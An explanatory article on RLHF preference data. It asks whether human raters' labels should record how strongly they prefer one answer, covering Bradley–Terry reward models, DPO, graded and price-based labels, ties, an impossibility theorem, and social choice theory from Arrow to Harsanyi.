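# Should human feedback for AI training record how strongly raters prefer an answer?

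## What raters are asked, and what a binary label leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer good, but most people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Usually, a rater (a person who judges model answers) reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. This binary label records that the rater preferred answer A to answer B, but not how strongly. The label is the same whether A reads a little more smoothly or B would have put somebody in hospital.

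A binary label records only ordinal information, which is the order in which the rater ranks the answers. Cardinal information would also include how much better one answer is than another. Graded labels are meant to capture some of this. The rater marks the better answer and also how much better it is, as a category, a number or a sum of money.

### From a label to a trained model

Much of the later practice follows the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then compared answers that mostly came from this fine-tuned model. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model produced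 new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. No human takes part in that last step, so whatever the raters knew about the difference between two answers can influence it only through the reward model's number.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects labels to numbers. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that

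$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}.$$

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal. With a gap of 2 it is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, and with a gap of 4 it is 98%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the chances the same. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and a gap of 2 corresponds to roughly 350 Elo points.

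To train the reward model, developers pick the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For a pair in which the rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower. The formula does not include how much better the rater found $y^+$. A single label also sets no target for the gap between the scores, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Only other labels or limits on the network keep the gap from growing further.

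Yet the sizes of the gaps matter a good deal in the step that follows. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, and the KL term penalizes drift from $\pi_0$, with weight $\lambda$. The first term averages scores over prompts, so a gain of 4 points on one prompt outweighs gains of 1 point on each of three others. Training therefore depends on the sizes of score differences, but the raters supply only an order, and the sizes come from the Bradley–Terry assumption.

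Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that skips the separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, if one ignores the limits of real networks:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves

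$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

which developers can minimise directly on the language model. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models, with $\lambda = 0.1$, as it reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DPO saves computation, but it takes the same pairs and the same binary labels, and it makes the same assumption about what a gap means.

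### Why comparisons in the first place

An alternative is to ask raters for a score and train on that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using raters' comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They decided against scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks.

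Christiano and colleagues also ran a test without human raters. A program that knew the true reward gave the network either the total for each clip, which the network learned to predict, or only which clip had the higher total. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. They attributed this to the scale of the rewards, which varied so widely that the exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where they clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

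Christiano and colleagues based their remark about consistency on practice and gave no figures for it. The experiment is about what a network can fit, not what a person can report. Both are arguments against scoring one item at a time, so neither applies to "A is much better than B", which is still a comparison. Christiano and colleagues also noted that the relative magnitude of rewards matters for learning on the robot tasks, which is why they would not clip rewards there. They expected to recover the magnitudes from the raters' choices.

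Later developers had more practical reasons for using binary comparisons. Meta said in *Llama 2* (2023) that it chose them because they let it collect the most diverse prompts. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), even when raters produce something richer, such as a batch of rankings, teams often reduce it to a chosen and a rejected answer because data in that form are easy to optimise against.

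### The forms of a graded label

Graded labels most commonly use a short list of categories. Meta's raters for Llama 2 chose an answer and then said whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". For Llama 3, the last category became "marginally better". In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's raters picked from six statements, with "much better", "better" and "slightly better" available for each response. The statements were numbered −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where −3 meant "Response 1 is much better than Response 2". A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale, with "much better" and "slightly better" on each side and "about the same" in the middle.

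Such categories give only partly cardinal information. They rank the differences between answers, so that "much better" is a bigger gap than "slightly better", but they do not fix how many slight improvements add up to a large one. A developer who codes the ratings as 1, 2 and 3 and does arithmetic with them is assuming that three slight improvements equal one large one, which the raters never said.

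Another way to measure strength of preference is to rate each answer separately and subtract. InstructGPT's raters gave every answer an overall mark from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) before ranking the whole set. NVIDIA's raters marked each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before comparing the two. In NVIDIA's data, Wang and colleagues found that the difference in helpfulness marks correlated closely with the stated preference (0.90). But among pairs with the same helpfulness mark, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. Five-point ratings can therefore give some idea of how far apart two answers are, but lose the order that a binary label would record.

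Sliders avoid the coarse steps. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants rated each answer on a cardinal scale. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, describes the scale as a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the scores of 1 to 100 hidden so that participants would not anchor on particular numbers. A slider can also record a preference between two items. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), participants compared pairs of images on criteria, using a slider that ran from −1 (strong preference for the left image) through 0 (neutral) to +1. That project concerned the design of public space, but the same kind of slider could also compare written answers.

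The most explicitly cardinal of these labels is a price. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected over 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay, meaning the amount a rater would pay to replace one answer with the other. They argue that $5 is worth five times $1 and that a dollar is worth the same on every prompt, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5. This holds if raters value money in proportion to the amount. The prices were also hypothetical, since raters did not have to pay them.

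### Ties

A scale needs a rule for pairs the rater cannot rank, and developers have adopted very different ones. Christiano and colleagues gave raters a "tie" key and counted each tie as half a vote for each clip. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a tie sets a target of zero for the gap between the two clips' scores, because the loss is lowest when they are equal. In this narrow sense, ties were the only information the original scheme collected about how strongly raters preferred a clip.

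OpenAI encouraged its raters to mark answers of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic let raters record how strongly they preferred an answer, but discarded every comparison at the weakest level and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. NVIDIA left out the tie option to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. It kept this policy for a larger successor dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

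*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public voting site where users talk to two models and vote for the one they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the site's interface also lets users choose a tie. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws on the same organisation's coding arena, where users compare two websites built by anonymous models, but its dataset of 6,858 votes excludes ties.

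Dropping ties removes the pairs with the smallest differences. The remaining preferences are clearer, and training then gives them all the same weight.

### Strength, confidence, agreement and importance

People use "strong preference" for several different things, and labels often mix them.

Preference strength is how much better a rater finds one answer than the other, while confidence is how sure the rater is of that verdict. Either can be high when the other is low. A rater who half understands a proof may think that answer A is correct and B worthless, but be far from certain. The same rater may be certain that A is better only because B has a comma missing. Meta's option "negligibly better/ unsure" covers both cases, so nobody can tell them apart afterwards. Christiano and colleagues had been more careful. Their raters pressed "tie" when they saw no difference and "can't tell" when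 they could not judge, and the "can't tell" pairs never entered the database.

Agreement is the share of raters in a group who prefer A. Halpern and colleagues define the probability in the Bradley–Terry model the same way, as the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers A. If 88% of raters do, the model assigns a score gap of 2, whether those raters find A wonderful or barely better. Anthropic found that, for a reward model trained on helpfulness data, score gaps predicted very well how often people chose each answer. This confirms only that the gap measures how predictable the choice is. Halpern and colleagues note that prominent systems often discard even this information by taking a majority vote over several raters, so that a pair that split the raters three to two looks the same as a unanimous one.

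NVIDIA's published labels combine how strongly raters preferred an answer with how far they agreed. Three to five raters judge each pair, and the overall label is the average of the three most similar verdicts, rounded to a whole number. Verdicts of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33 and become 0, although raters could not choose a tie. About 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were labelled 0, and NVIDIA excluded them from training as low-confidence. A label of 2 might come from three raters who all said "better", or from one who said "slightly better", one "better" and one "much better".

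Importance concerns how much is at stake in the prompt. Whitfill and Slocum compare a pair of answers that are identical except for an obvious spelling error with a pair in which one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would confidently make the same choice in each case, so neither agreement nor confidence shows that the right choice is worth more in the second. A category scale may not show it either, because "much better" doesn't specify whether the rater should consider only this prompt or every prompt the model might meet. A rater who considers only this prompt could reasonably call a good limerick "much better" than a bad one. Asking for a price encourages the rater to consider the full range of prompts, since money is worth the same on all of them.

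*ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judge each pair of answers and mark their preference as clear or slight. The paper tests the stated strength, the time a rater took and the agreement among the four as separate inputs.

### Whose judgment the label records

"How much better is A?" means something different to a rater reporting a taste than to one applying a standard. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* selected the answer they themselves would prefer to receive. Arena's users vote on replies to their own prompts, and PRISM's participants chose their own topics. Because these people are reporting their own tastes, two of them who disagree about how much better an answer is may both be right.

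OpenAI's contractors judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so they had to infer what those people wanted. OpenAI has published an excerpt from its instructions for the final evaluations (the priorities during training were somewhat different). The excerpt defines helpful, truthful and harmless output at length, but raters were to decide borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant helping with the task. Christiano and colleagues' instructions left less to personal judgment. For one robot, raters were to choose the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use height to decide near-ties. Anthropic's raters were somewhere in between. They were asked which reply was more helpful and honest or, when they were trying to provoke the model, more harmful, but Anthropic largely left it to them to define those words.

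Under OpenAI's instructions, raters should normally put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But they should prefer an answer that is "much more helpful" and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject is a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. To follow this rule, a rater has to estimate how much the answers differ in helpfulness and in truthfulness or harmlessness, judge how important the prompt is, and weigh the differences against each other. The resulting ranking records none of these estimates. Raters under guidelines like these already judge how large differences are, but it is an open question whether they can record those judgments in a form that means the same thing from one rater to the next.

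### What the published datasets recorded

| Data | What a rater recorded | Ties | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Better of two video clips | "Tie", and separately "can't tell" | Task instructions |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rating of 1–7 for each answer, then a ranking | Encouraged, but not used in training | Guidelines |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, 2022 | Better (or more harmful) answer, and strength | None; weakest level left out | Mostly raters' own intuitions |
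| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Better answer, four levels of strength | Forced choice | Guidelines |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | Better answer, four levels; sometimes an edited, improved answer | No tie level | Much as for Llama 2 |
| *Chatbot Arena*, 2024 | Vote for one of two models | Tie option | Personal |
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024 | Slider position for each answer | Only as equal scores | Personal |
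| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024 | Six steps from −3 to 3; ratings on five-point scales | No option; zeros arise from averaging | Guidelines |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | The same six steps, with a short reason | As in HelpSteer2 | Guidelines, some specialist raters |
| Whitfill and Slocum, 2025 | Stated willingness to pay | A price of zero would be one | Raters' own valuation |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Five-point comparison | "About the same" | Personal |
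| *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, 2026 | Vote for one of two websites | Left out | Personal |

Only three of these twelve collected nothing beyond a choice or a tie. Most of the others asked raters for some measure of degree, and the developer reduced it to a binary label later, when preparing the data. OpenAI's raters scored answers out of seven, but OpenAI trained on the rankings. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the pair of best and worst counts as much as the pair of best and second best. Anthropic collected preference strengths but said it would use them only to drop the weakest level. Meta used its strength categories in the loss for Llama 2 and to select pairs for Llama 3. A developer in Anthropic's position has already asked raters how strong their preferences are, and now has to decide whether their answers are good enough to train on.

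The table leaves out what the leading companies ask their raters today, which is largely secret. Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected the data, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

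## Theory for one rater: can strength be recovered from binary choices?

If developers could work out preference strength from binary labels, they would have little reason to ask raters for it. In August 2025, Whitfill and Slocum published a proof that binary labels can leave a developer unable to tell which of two models is better, however many labels there are. The proof assumes that a rater who compares the same two answers always gives the same verdict. Real raters sometimes change their verdict, and the main defence of binary labels relies on this inconsistency.

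### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer who ranks whole models. A model here is a rule that gives, for each prompt, the probability of every possible answer. They assume four standard axioms of decision theory: the ranking covers every pair of models, never runs in a circle, has no sudden jumps, and does not reverse when one mixes both models with the same third one. A ranking of this kind always agrees with a sum:

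$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is how much the developer values answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The training algorithm receives binary labels, each comparing two answers to the same prompt. It must pick one model from a given list of feasible models, meaning those that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the starting model. According to the theorem, no algorithm can pick the developer's favourite for every possible list and every possible ranking.

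The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for the dose of a drug and the other for a birthday poem. Model A gives the better answer about the dose, and model B writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both of these judgments, but one cares more about doses and would choose A, while the other cares more about poems and would choose B. Their binary labels are identical, because each label concerns a single prompt and they agree on every prompt. The algorithm therefore returns the same model to both, so one of them gets the model they wouldn't have chosen. Extra labels don't help, since the two developers would agree on those as well.

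Whitfill and Slocum also give an example in which model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, a gain of 100, while model B has better style on two other prompts, a gain of 0.2 each. A is better overall, by 100 to 0.4, but B wins on two prompts out of three. If avoiding the medical error had been worth only 0.3, B would have been the better model, and the labels would have been the same.

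The theorem concerns a single preference, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's, so it would hold even if all raters agreed. Conflict between raters is a separate difficulty. The theorem is also a worst-case result over all the rankings a developer might have. An algorithm that treats every prompt as equally important will serve some developers well, and the theorem does not quantify how much the others lose. It also does not rule out using other information. A developer who knows that medical prompts matter more can manually give them extra weight, although this would not distinguish a dangerous medical answer from a clumsy one.

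If one feasible model gave the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers would be enough to find it. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) go further and argue that a reward model only ever needs to get the order right. This is true of best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, because any scores in the right order lead to the same pick. But the usual RLHF objective also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which determine how strongly each prompt affects training.

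Training does seem to make trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average loss fell. This is only suggestive, because a higher loss on a pair doesn't necessarily mean that the model now writes a worse answer. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe a related obstacle in tasks such as deep research and trip planning, where a person has to judge the outcome and success is a matter of degree.

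### Strength in the noise

The defence of binary labels is that people make more mistakes when two answers are close. The Bradley–Terry model can express this with a parameter β for how consistently a rater chooses the better answer. Writing $u$ for the utility of an answer to the rater,

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(A)-u(B))\big).$$

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a very high β the rater almost never errs. A developer who knew β and the choice rates could calculate the gaps. For example, if β is 1, a choice rate of 73% means a gap of 1.

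Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for agents that act over many steps, with people comparing stretches of behaviour. Given unlimited comparisons and noise of exactly this form, the choice rates determine the reward of every step the agent could take. If the rater never errs, the comparisons reveal only the order of preference, so a rater who errs in this way is more informative than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds would not reveal the size of the gaps.

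An appendix to *ResponseRank* explains how ordinary training could recover preference strength from binary choices. Suppose raters choose the more cautious answer in 88 of 100 similar pairs. The average Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the cautious answers about 2 points higher. A wider gap would reduce the total loss on the 88 pairs by less than it increased the total loss on the other 12. Giving each answer a single score also imposes some consistency, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Neural networks also tend to give similar answers similar scores, so a label on one pair affects the estimates for others like it.

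That last effect is essential because developers usually collect only one label per pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, N answers appear once each in N/2 comparisons, which is too few to estimate N separate scores. The reward model instead uses every label to fit a single function that turns an embedding (a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer) into a score. Sun and colleagues prove that the gaps between these scores approach the true gaps as labels accumulate. They assume that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and that the noise follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and answer.

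Simulations in *ResponseRank* give the defence some support. On synthetic data with known utilities, a Bradley–Terry model trained only on choices learned gaps that correlated with the true gaps, even when the choices had no noise. But a positive correlation is easy to get, since items far apart in the order also tend to be far apart in utility. Models that also had a simulated signal of strength learned the gaps better.

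### When the noise differs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice is a problem for this defence. Nearly every rater rejects both, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns about the same value to correcting each.

Strength matters most when the score gap between two answers is large, but large gaps are the hardest to measure from binary choices, partly because choice rates level off near 100%. With β = 1, a rater picks the worse answer about once in 400 choices if the gap is 6, and about once in 3,000 if it is 8. A thousand labels would contain two or three such choices at a gap of 6 and usually none at a gap of 8. The bound that Sun and colleagues derive for the error in a score gap also grows without limit as the choice rate nears 0% or 100%, and they conclude that developers should compare answers that are fairly close in reward.

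Knowing the choice rates exactly would still not be enough if some prompts are harder to judge than others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise scale $q(x)$ that depends on the prompt:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{q(x)}\right).$$

A gap of 1 with noise 1 and a gap of 5 with noise 5 both give a choice rate of σ(1), or 73%. Multiplying all the gaps on a prompt and its noise by the same number leaves every choice rate unchanged. The rates therefore measure a gap only relative to the noise on its own prompt, so the developer cannot use them to find out what they needed to know, whether the gap between two doses is larger than the gap between two poems.

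The makers of rating scales for handwriting and children's drawings had assumed that two differences are equal if people notice them equally often. The psychologist Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) that this holds only if the specimens are all equally ambiguous. In *Time will tell* (2021), the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer note more generally that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about the noise, and they use response times to get around this.

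Binary labels do not show whether the noise varies between prompts. One way to test the Bradley–Terry model is to add up the log odds around a loop of comparisons, from A to B to C and back to A. The sum must be zero if each answer has a single score. But noise that is the same for all answers to a prompt only stretches or shrinks that prompt's scores, so the sum stays zero even if the noise differs from one prompt to the next.

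*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) assumes that raters have limited attention and that some differences take more of it to find, so the noise varies from pair to pair. An even split may mean that two answers are about equally good ("hard because close"), or that they differ a great deal and raters missed it, as they might miss a subtle error in a fluent answer ("hard because hidden"). If attention can vary freely, any set of rewards that agrees with the majority choices will fit the choice rates perfectly, because the attention on each pair can be set to the log odds divided by the reward gap. The choice rates then reveal nothing about the rewards beyond their order, so the impossibility theorem applies to noisy raters too. If raters also have default habits, such as favouring a familiar format, any rewards can fit, including ones with the wrong order, and more labels of the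 same kind do not help.

Developers who fit the Bradley–Terry model anyway may get the order of the answers wrong, as well as the sizes of the differences between them. In an example from Xing, three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters might choose the best answer over the middle one 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the fitted model scores the middle answer above the best one because the middle answer beats the worst so often.

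It is less clear how far real votes depart from the model. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena and found that 4.2% of the pattern could not be explained by any single set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The departure is probably real but small, and pooling votes across prompts and people could produce it even if every rater paid attention. The result also does not show whether noise differs between prompts.

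A more direct check is to compare inferred strength with stated strength. Whitfill and Slocum did this with their price data and found that a model trained on prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on binary labels. This suggests that binary training misses information raters can express in money, though the model trained on prices may also have learned how these particular raters use them. Whitfill and Slocum also make a weaker argument, that the real prices are more peaked and have thinner tails than the logistic distribution they expect under Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry describes the noise on a given pair, whereas the spread of prices over thousands of different pairs also depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

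### What money-valued labels add

Whitfill and Slocum prove a positive theorem for labels that record a price $w$, the most a rater would pay to get answer $y'$ instead of $y$. They train the reward model to minimise

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2,$$

which, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, sets a target for every gap. With enough of this data, the theorem says, maximising the learned reward selects the developer's favourite from any list of feasible models.

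To see why, it helps to know how much of $r$ a developer has to learn. Two reward functions rank all models the same way exactly when

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

The amount $b(x)$ can safely differ from prompt to prompt because every model answers every prompt, so $b(x)$ adds the same total to each model. But the factor $a$ must be the same for all prompts. Money gives the developer this common unit, which binary labels do not provide.

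The theorem needs strong assumptions. Utility must be linear in money, and the stated prices must equal the true gaps, or at least be right on average. The data must also cover every prompt with every pair of answers, which is impossible for natural language. A developer with price data would therefore have to rely on the network to generalise from a small sample, just as defenders of binary labels do. The theorem shows that prices are the right kind of information, but not that 25,000 of them are enough. A rater who prices a single answer does not consider how often users will send that prompt, so the developer has to account for that frequency in training.

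Strength categories such as "slightly better" do not meet these conditions because there is no fixed rate for converting one category into another. Khorasani and colleagues turn the categories into margins, which are the score gaps required by the training loss, and ask when these margins would reveal a prompt's noise scale. A single pair of answers never reveals it, and three answers do so only if the margins don't add up. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, then offsets of 2, 1 and 0 for the three answers reproduce all the margins, and the scale remains unknown. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, no set of offsets fits and the scale can be worked out. Even then, one must know the exact scores behind the choices, which labels do not provide. Because most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair, Khorasani and colleagues estimate the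 scale from features of the prompt, and they don't claim that the estimate is the true noise.

### Other binary questions

The impossibility theorem covers labels that compare two answers to the same prompt. Binary questions of other kinds can escape it.

The obvious approach is to ask which whole model is better. In the case of the dose and the poem, the developer would say "A" or "B", which would solve the problem. For real models this is very expensive. Whitfill and Slocum think a labeler might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. Small packages of changes are easier to judge, such as the correct dose against two better poems. For one of their experiments, Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. But the number of possible packages grows very quickly with the number of prompts.

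Offering raters gambles would take fewer questions. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries over an agent's possible histories determine the total reward of each history, up to the choice of unit and zero point, even when the person choosing never errs. In the medical example, one could offer the developer a choice between a guaranteed style improvement worth 0.2 and a small chance of avoiding the medical error. A developer who is indifferent when the chance is 0.2% values avoiding the error 500 times as much as the style improvement, since 0.002 × 100 = 0.2. Each question has a binary answer, and about ten questions, each halving the remaining range, would locate the chance at which the developer is indifferent to within a tenth of a percentage point. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices as a possible way to collect cardinal feedback in future, but raters would have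 to think sensibly about chances as small as 0.2%.

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method, comparing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Raters should make fewer mistakes this way, because two answers by the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. They tested this with simulated raters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using six language models and 40,000 labels for each reward model. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels were better at picking the best of 500 answers than those trained on same-prompt labels. The advantage was large when the two answers in each same-prompt pair were similar in quality, and shrank when each pair contained the best and worst of ten answers.

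Cross-prompt labels of this kind only partly avoid the theorem, because they compare the levels of two answers and the developer needs to compare gaps. Levels are sometimes enough to tell which gap is larger. If a rater's order, from best to worst, is correct dose, good poem, poor poem, wrong dose, the gap between the doses must be larger because the poems lie inside it. But if the order is correct dose, wrong dose, good poem, poor poem, either gap could be larger. Even in the first case, the order does not show how many better poems would make up for one wrong dose.

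It is also unclear what a rater should base a comparison across prompts on. Same-prompt labels don't fix how score levels compare across prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) contrasts this with training on numerical ratings, which does fix the average score on each prompt. Levels matter in *PerSPL* (2026), which needs to judge single answers by whether their scores pass a threshold. They don't matter for choosing between models, as shown earlier with $b(x)$, so a developer's ranking of models doesn't determine whether a good poem is "better" than a passable answer about a drug dose. A human rater would have to invent a standard. The simulated raters in Sun and colleagues' experiments were reward models, which can score any answer. But if they were trained only on same-prompt comparisons, as is usual, their training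 data didn't determine how their scores compare across prompts.

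## Theory for many raters: what it takes to add up intensities

Suppose a developer knows exactly how strongly each rater prefers each answer. The raters may still disagree, and the developer has to combine their preferences. Say 60% of raters find answer A slightly better than B, by 0.1, and the other 40% find B much better than A, by 0.9. A majority vote picks A. But the average gain from choosing A over B is

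$$0.6\times 0.1-0.4\times 0.9=-0.30,$$

so B has the higher average utility.

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and its founders argued about cases like this long before language models existed. Much of the argument is about whether one person's 0.1 and another person's 0.9 can be put on the same scale, as the calculation above assumes.

### Arrow's theorem leaves intensity out

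In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules can turn people's individual rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he wanted a rule to meet:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
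- No one person's strict preferences always decide the result.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and not on where they put other options. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If one rater ranks three answers ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

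Arrow excluded preference strength from the start. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to the utility of another, so in his view a rule could not have used the information. His theorem therefore doesn't justify ignoring strength. It also doesn't settle the 60–40 example, because with only two answers majority voting meets all five conditions, and it picks A.

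Training on binary labels avoids Arrow's impossibility by breaking the independence condition. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited labels and a free choice of score for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn comparison answer. An answer's position among the others acts as a rough substitute for strength. Suppose the developer also samples answers C, D and E, the 60% rank the five ABCDE, and the 40% rank them BCDEA. On average A beats 2.4 of the other four answers and B beats 3.4, so B gets the higher score. A would have won if the developer had sampled only A and B. A also wins if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, because 60% of raters prefer it to every other answer.

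### Sen: strengths need a common unit

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 by letting each person submit a utility for every option instead of a ranking. He found that this alone does not remove the impossibility. If utilities cannot be compared between people, then person $i$'s utilities $W_i$ carry the same information as $a_iW_i+b_i$, where $a_i$ is any positive number, $b_i$ is any number, and both can differ from person to person. Multiplying the utilities of the 60% by ten turns their gap of 0.1 into 1, so the average gain from A becomes 0.6 − 0.36 = +0.24, and A wins. If both sets of numbers describe the same raters equally well, there is no fact about which answer has the higher average.

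A developer could therefore have a perfect record of each rater's preference strengths and still be unable to add them up. Adding them requires a multiplier $a$ that is the same for every rater, just as weighing prompts against each other required one that was the same for every prompt. The constants $b_i$ can still differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that, given a common unit, summing utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions. But other rules also meet them under other kinds of comparability, and Sen's result is not a reason to prefer the sum.

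### Harsanyi: a reason to sum

John Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries over outcomes, which suits language models well, since a model gives each possible answer some probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three assumptions. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does the overall ranking. Also, if a lottery $p$ is at least as good as $q$ for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall ranking must agree with a weighted sum,

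$$V(p)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_p[u_i],\qquad w_i>0,$$

where $u_i$ is a utility function that represents person $i$'s ranking of lotteries.

The proof idea is fairly simple. Two lotteries must be equally good overall if everyone is indifferent between them, so overall value can depend only on individual utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person an expected utility halfway between what the two lotteries give separately, and the overall value must be halfway as well. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, has this property for every mixture of lotteries.

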